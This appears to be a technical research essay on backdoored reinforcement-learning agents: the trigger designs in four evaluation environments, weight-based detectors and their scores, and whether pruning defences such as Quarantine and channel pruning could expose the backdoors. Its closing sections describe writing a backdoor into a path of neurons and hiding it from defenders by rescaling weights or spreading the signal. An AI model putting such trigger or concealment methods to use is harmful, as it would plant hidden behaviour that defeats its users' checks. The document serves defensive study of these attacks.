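*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes four environments in which the evaluators trained clean and backdoored agents. The evaluators chose triggers less like image patches than the one in *TrojDRL*.

In LavaWorld, the agent crosses a grid to a green goal square through a single gap in a line of lava. It sees only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it, each described by three integers, so an observation has 147 numbers. Reaching the goal at step t of a possible T earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, so an agent that arrives halfway through the allotted time earns 0.55. The trigger replaces every number o in the observation with a × o + b, where the attacker chooses a and b. While the trigger is present, the agent earns its reward by entering the lava instead of reaching the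 goal.

Randomized LavaWorld places lava at random. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, the same shape that Vyas and colleagues used in their activation experiments. Random placement could produce this cross by chance, so the attacker only has to change the rewards.

In the third environment, Colorful Memory, the agent has to remember an object it sees in a room, walk down a corridor and turn towards the matching object at the far end. The trigger is a pattern of wall colours, which the agent can no longer see by the time it reaches either object. The agent's network is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one step to the next.

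In the last environment, a version of Safety Gymnasium, a wheeled agent drives to a green target and avoids a red obstacle while other objects wander around. If those objects start to flank or tail the agent, a backdoored agent heads for the obstacle. The agent's observations (distances and directions) and actions (driving the left and right wheels) are continuous.

### Weight detectors do well on small policies

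For the two lava environments, the report includes results from detectors that read only the weights. All three were classifiers trained on policies already labelled clean or backdoored:

| What the detector reads | LavaWorld: AUC | LavaWorld: cross-entropy | Randomized LavaWorld: AUC | Randomized LavaWorld: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics of the weights | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
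| Histograms of weights and eigenvalues | 0.98 | 0.20 | not given | not given |
| Individual weights, in the linear classifier of Huster and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a detector assigned to the correct answer, so lower is better. A detector that answered 50% for every policy would score 0.69. The linear classifier ranked the Randomized LavaWorld policies fairly well, but by this measure its probabilities were no better than a constant 50%. Another entry on the same leaderboard reached an AUC of 1.0 and a cross-entropy of 0.06.

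Policies were among the easier cases for these methods. The summary statistics had an AUC of only 0.75 in an object-detection round, and the histograms had 0.68 in an image-classification round. One reason may be that the policy networks can be small, since a simple fully connected network is enough to solve either lava task. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models, where a backdoor requires larger changes to individual weights.

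The linear classifier needed many labelled policies. Huster and colleagues had 238 for LavaWorld and 222 for Randomized LavaWorld, with two architectures in each round. A defender who had to train that many agents would need a working simulator and a way to poison it.

Sorting the weights made no difference to the AUC on LavaWorld and slightly lowered it on Randomized LavaWorld, from 0.89 to 0.87. This is puzzling because these policies started from random weights, and for image classifiers trained that way, sorting usually helped a great deal by removing differences in neuron order. Perhaps many of the policies shared the same starting values. The signal could also be in weights whose position means the same thing in every policy, such as the output biases, each of which belongs to one action.

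The final report also gives results for three of the agent rounds by team:

| Environment | Policies | Detectors counted | Mean AUC | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 296 | 19, from 5 teams | 0.989 | 0.300 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 17, from 5 teams | 0.947 | 0.391 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 8, from 4 teams | 0.950 | 0.294 |

These averages exclude detectors that scored below a minimum, so they overstate how well a typical entry did. The table also lists teams rather than methods. Some detectors may have run the policies as well as read their weights, which makes the last two rows weaker evidence for a signal in the weights alone.

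### Better agents may be harder to catch

Reese and colleagues also found that better-performing policies were harder to classify. In Colorful Memory, the detectors were 95% accurate on policies whose average clean reward was below 0.915 and 85% accurate on the rest. In Safety Gymnasium, their accuracy fell from 94% to 84% for policies that succeeded at least 98.5% of the time in one of the test settings. This could matter in practice because an attacker who wants people to use a policy will supply a good one.

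However, these figures come from fewer policies than the counts suggest. The report lists 816 "models" for Colorful Memory, which is 48 policies multiplied by 17 detectors. Likewise, the lower-reward group of 136 is eight policies. Detection accuracy was only 29% for one pattern of wall colours, which means that 5 of 17 detectors were right about a single policy. It is impossible to tell whether that pattern is hard to detect or that policy was unusual.

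Network shape mattered in Safety Gymnasium too, where deeper and narrower networks were harder to classify. For Randomized LavaWorld, the statistical model behind this analysis fitted too poorly to support any conclusions.

These results don't show that the backdoors are sparse. The detectors combine signals from many weights, and those signals may have little to do with the trigger. A backdoored LavaWorld agent has learned to reach both the goal and the lava, so its weights may differ from a clean agent's simply because it learned two tasks. Clean agents trained on two harmless tasks would make a better comparison group. The evaluators also used the same cross throughout Randomized LavaWorld, so the scores for that round give little evidence of how the detectors would do on a new trigger. In the object-detection round, the linear classifier failed because the triggers and other conditions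 changed.

### How much of a clean policy can go

Iterative magnitude pruning works on agents. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) applied it to networks with three hidden layers on three simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The pruned networks that kept their original starting weights did better than random networks of the same size, as Frankle and Carbin had found for image classifiers.

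In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) tested whether the learning method affects how far a network can be pruned. They trained some agents by reinforcement learning and others to imitate an expert. The imitators learned to match the expert's action probabilities on states the expert visited, which is close to ordinary supervised learning. They then applied iterative magnitude pruning to both groups.

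The return of the reinforcement-learning agents started to fall at a clearly lower sparsity. Vischer and colleagues attribute this to the additional need to explore. An agent that learns by trial and error produces its own data, which change as it improves, and a weight that looks unimportant at the end of training may have been needed earlier.

They also tested whether the mask or the starting values mattered more by shuffling each in turn. In fully connected policies, shuffling the starting values of the remaining weights usually did little harm if the mask stayed the same, but shuffling the mask as well did much more damage. The starting values mattered more in convolutional agents.

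The masks often disconnected whole inputs. A simulated walker with 22 inputs could still learn to perform at full level with 11 of them, and a four-legged agent needed 22 of its 28. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, pruning removed the connections to enemy bullets more than one step away, since the agent only had to dodge the ones about to hit it.

This might help against triggers placed in inputs that clean play doesn't use, such as the unused number in the Boxing game's memory that Bharti and colleagues chose, or the empty corner of the screen used for other Atari triggers. Pruning and retraining an agent in a clean simulator should tend to cut the connections to such inputs, since they don't help it play. In a poisoned simulator, those inputs affect the reward, so pruning would be more likely to keep them. A defender could then check a map of the surviving inputs for any that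 the agent shouldn't need. This is a prediction, because Vischer and colleagues did not train any backdoored agents. It also wouldn't help against the lava cross, which appears in squares that the agent has to watch anyway.

### Atari agents with 1% of their weights

Larger experiments have mostly used gradual pruning, which deletes weights during a single training run and takes much less compute than repeated retraining. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Graesser, Evci and colleagues, 2022) compared gradual pruning with three methods that keep the network sparse from the start. The experiments covered sparsities from 50% to 99% on 15 Atari games, five simulated robots and three simple control tasks.

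On average, policies could lose 80% to 90% of their weights without performing worse, but the limit varied by task. On Qbert, none of the methods matched the full network at any sparsity, while sparse networks retained performance especially well on Ms. Pac-Man and a simulated humanoid. Gradual pruning often gave the best results, and random masks fixed before training performed poorly.

Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, used the same gradual method on larger networks. Their agents estimate the return from each possible action and usually pick the highest. The sparsity at training step t is:

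s(t) = s_F × [1 − (1 − (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀))³]

Here s_F is the final sparsity. Pruning starts at t₀, 20% of the way through training, and ends at t₁, 80% of the way through. Most of the pruning happens early. With a final sparsity of 95%, the network has lost 83% of its weights halfway through training.

In one experiment, DQN, the standard value-based agent, used a 15-layer residual network with convolutional layers three times their original width. Pruning 90% or 95% of this network improved the agent's score by 33%, and pruning 99% left the score about the same. Pruning improved DQN little when it used the older, smaller Atari network. In tests of an agent with a separate policy network on five simulated robots, pruning helped on two and made no real difference on the other three.

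These results affect where a defender would have to look for a winning Trojan ticket. Quarantine relies on a sparsity at which the network has lost its normal ability but still responds to the trigger. A policy that plays well with 10% of its weights can't reach that point before about round 10 of iterative pruning, and one that plays well with 1% can't reach it before about round 21. These estimates are rough because gradual and iterative pruning could reach their limits at different sparsities.

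The results also suggest that many policies have more capacity than they need. Obando-Ceron and colleagues cite earlier work that found many neurons in reinforcement-learning agents go dormant during training. Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that are barely active on clean inputs, so it could flag many neurons even in a clean policy. Deleting them might reduce return only slightly, but finding them would not show whether the policy has a backdoor. Spare capacity may also make weight analysis harder, as Reese and colleagues argue for networks in general. The good scores on small LavaWorld policies therefore may not carry over to an Atari network that has a hundred times more weights than it needs.

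### Quarantine without a dataset

A single search of arXiv for pruning defences in agents found no test of a winning Trojan ticket in a policy, but such a test may well exist elsewhere. One of the papers it returned, by Li and colleagues, describes a method for repairing backdoored classifiers, not policies.

Much of Quarantine has some counterpart for agents:

| In Quarantine | For an agent | Main difficulty |
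|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training set | Untrusted simulator, or a fixed recording of play | A simulator produces different data for each pruned agent |
| Training error | Lost return | Return is noisy, and measuring it requires playing |
| Chance accuracy | The return from random play | It differs between games |
| Target class | Target action | Some backdoors have no fixed target action |
| Noise images | Random observations | Some triggers are sequences |

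Quarantine retrains on the same poisoned images in every round, whereas an agent collects new experience each time. A heavily pruned agent may play too badly to reach the places where the trigger appears. In Colorful Memory, for example, an agent that never leaves the first room would not learn how the trigger changes the reward at the end of the corridor.

The number of frames is also a problem. Kiourti and colleagues trained each Atari agent on 80 million frames, so 34 full training runs would take about 2.7 billion. Vischer and colleagues limited each round to 2.5 million frames on Atari to reduce computation. At the poisoning rate in *TrojDRL*, a round of that length would include only about 625 poisoned frames, compared with the 20,000 that Kiourti and colleagues used. The backdoor might then disappear because the agent rarely saw the trigger, regardless of how pruning affected it.

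Offline reinforcement learning is a closer match because the agent learns from a fixed recording of someone else's play. The defender could use the same recording in every round, so the share of poisoned steps would stay the same. Obando-Ceron and colleagues showed that gradual pruning works in this setting, using clean recordings of 17 Atari games. A company that trains an agent on a purchased recording would be in much the same position as Quarantine's defender.

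Resetting the weights may be easier for agents than for classifiers. Quarantine must reset a classifier to its weights from the third pass over the data, but Vischer and colleagues found that resetting an agent to its original starting values was enough. The defender would still need a saved copy of those values.

**The Trojan score.** A defender with a simulator could replace the error with the loss of return. If J is the average return, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the pruned policy and its briefly retrained copy, then:

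Trojan score = [J(φ₁) + J(φ₂)] / 2 − min over α from 0 to 1 of J(α φ₁ + (1 − α) φ₂)

A network's error on a fixed training set is always the same, but a policy's return varies from one episode to the next. Suppose the defender tests 30 mixtures for 100 episodes each, and one episode's return has a standard deviation of 400. Each average then has a standard error of 40. Even if all the mixtures were equally good, the worst of the 30 averages would typically be about 80 points below the true average, so the score would be around 80 with no barrier. Testing one pruned policy this way takes 3,000 episodes. Starting every mixture from the same set of random conditions could reduce the noise.

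With a recording, the defender could instead use the error in the agent's predictions of future reward, which doesn't require any play. But that error can be small even for a useless agent, because in a game that rarely gives a reward, a network that predicts zero everywhere is nearly always close to correct.

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For an agent, chance performance is the return from random actions, which the defender has to measure separately for each game. As with a collapsed classifier, a pruned policy that always takes the attacker's target action could be mistaken for a winning Trojan ticket, so a researcher would need to report how often the policy takes that action without the trigger.

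When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, the defender can look for the backdoor's target action by searching for the smallest trigger for each action, as Quarantine does for each class. The difficulty is deciding when the smallest trigger is suspiciously small. With only two actions, such as pushing a cart left or right, the outlier rule from Neural Cleanse can never flag either one. The median lies halfway between the two trigger norms, so both are the same distance from it, and the anomaly index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

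With four actions, the rule can be too sensitive. If the norms are 75, 100, 110 and 120, the median is 105, the median distance is 10 and the lowest norm has an index of 2.02, just enough to count as infected. That norm is only 29% below the median. In the clean, unpruned CIFAR-10 network of Chen and colleagues, the lowest of ten norms was 46% below the median, but its index was only about 1. A clean policy may also use one action most of the time, and a small change would then be enough to produce that action.

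When actions are continuous, the defender has no list of actions to search. Policies of this kind often output the mean and variance of a distribution, from which the agent draws its action. A defender could divide the range of each action into intervals and search each one, but this would not suit the backdoor in Safety Gymnasium, which has no single target action. Driving into an obstacle on the left takes different wheel speeds from driving into one on the right. An untargeted backdoor has no target action either. The defender could instead search for whatever makes the return collapse, but that would again require a simulator and trusted rewards.

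For noise inputs, random pixels are an easy substitute for Atari screens. LavaWorld observations must be whole numbers that stand for walls, lava and so on, so it is harder to improve a trigger in small steps. The LavaWorld trigger also changes nearly every number in the observation, so a penalty that favours small masks would push the search away from it.

Testing a recurrent policy requires sequences of inputs, because its response depends on earlier inputs. In Colorful Memory, the trigger appears well before the agent makes the wrong turn, so a search for an immediate change in action could miss the trigger's effect. The 25-step sequences in *PolicyCleanse* are longer still.

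### Which would fail first, the game or the backdoor?

Vischer and colleagues found that supervised policies could lose more weights before they got worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning could. This gives some reason to expect that certain backdoors would survive pruning longer than the ability to play normally. In a targeted *TrojDRL* attack, the agent gets an immediate reward for taking one fixed action whenever it sees the patch, which is much like a supervised task. Playing the game well takes exploration and planning, so pruning might damage that ability first.

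The LavaWorld backdoor, in contrast, requires the agent to find the lava and steer towards it, which takes nearly the same skills as avoiding it. An agent pruned so heavily that it can't find its way to the goal probably can't carry out the backdoor properly either. It might still end up in the lava by accident, so a low return when the trigger is present wouldn't prove that the backdoor had survived.

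A fair test would therefore need both kinds of backdoor. It would compare each backdoored agent with a clean one pruned in the same way, and report actions as well as returns.

### Fifteen channels in an Atari network

Channel Lipschitzness pruning is easier to transfer because it uses only the weights. A common Atari network has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 channels. The rule can delete fewer than 1/(1 + u²) of the channels in a layer, so the most it could delete is:

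| Layer | Channels | u = 3 | u = 5 | u = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 64 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 64 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

With u at 3, that is at most 15 of the 160 channels. The backdoor would have to depend on those few channels, and their scores would have to stand out from the rest of their layers.

The convolutional layers also have only 77,824 weights, while the fully connected layer that follows has about 1.6 million, or roughly 95% of the network's total. A backdoor could develop in that layer, where the convolutional rule doesn't apply. A defender could extend the rule to the layer's 512 neurons by scoring each one by the Euclidean norm of its incoming weights. With u at 3, the rule could delete up to 51 of them. The network usually has no batch normalisation, so the score would also lack the stored variances, which may have helped in the image experiments.

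A more basic concern is that high sensitivity may be normal in a policy. An image classifier rarely needs to react strongly when a few pixels change, because the correct label usually stays the same. A Breakout agent does, because the ball is only a few pixels wide and its position determines where the paddle should go. The bullets in Space Invaders are similar. In a clean agent, the channels with the highest scores may be the ones that track these small objects, and deleting them could ruin its play.

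Some triggers on agents don't require high sensitivity. The Boxing trigger changes an unused number from 0 to 255. If the network receives that number unscaled, a weight of 0.05 adds 12.75 to a neuron's sum. The neuron can therefore respond strongly to the trigger without large weights, and its score could be ordinary. The LavaWorld trigger can also make a large change. With a = 1 and b = 5, it moves the observation by 5 × √147, or about 61, whereas changing a single number by 5 moves it by 5.

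Channel pruning in agents probably works best when the trigger is a small patch that forces one action, as in *TrojDRL*. Even then, the defender would have to check the clean return after pruning, which takes a simulator. With only a recording of ordinary play, the defender could at least measure how often the pruned policy picks the same actions as the original.

### A backdoor written into a path of neurons

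Channel scores might be more useful than Quarantine against a backdoor that an attacker writes directly into a finished policy. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), the attacker takes over a path of neurons that runs from the first layer to the output. The first neuron responds to the trigger, and each later neuron on the path amplifies the signal:

q_l(x′) = γ × q_{l−1}(x′)

Here x′ is an observation with the trigger, q_l is the output of the path's neuron in layer l, and γ is the amplification per layer. If γ is 3, a signal of 1 in the first layer becomes 9 two layers later. The last neuron on the path then suppresses every action except the attacker's target.

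This is about as sparse as a backdoor can be, and deleting a single neuron on the path would break it. The channel rule's limits allow that deletion, since when u is 3 the rule can delete at least one outlier from any layer of more than ten neurons. A neuron that multiplies the signal by γ needs an incoming weight of γ, so its score is at least γ. If the other neurons in its layer have scores around 1, a neuron with a γ of 3 would probably stand out.

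*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* also uses pruning in its theory, to bound how much the backdoor changes expected return when the trigger is absent. Without the trigger, the backdoor path is inactive, and the backdoored policy behaves like the original policy with the neurons the attacker took over removed. The upper bound on the difference in expected return between the original and pruned policies grows with the size of the removed weights, so taking over neurons with small weights should least affect performance without the trigger. In a policy with many nearly unused neurons, the attacker may have many suitable ones to choose from.

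An attacker who expects a defender to check the scores could hide the path by rescaling weights between layers, which would move much of the amplification into the first or last layer. Rescaling could also defeat channel pruning in image classifiers. Alternatively, the attacker could spread the signal over many parallel paths, so that each needs less amplification. The backdoor would then no longer be confined to a few neurons, and a detector trained on policies with poisoned rewards might not recognise it either.
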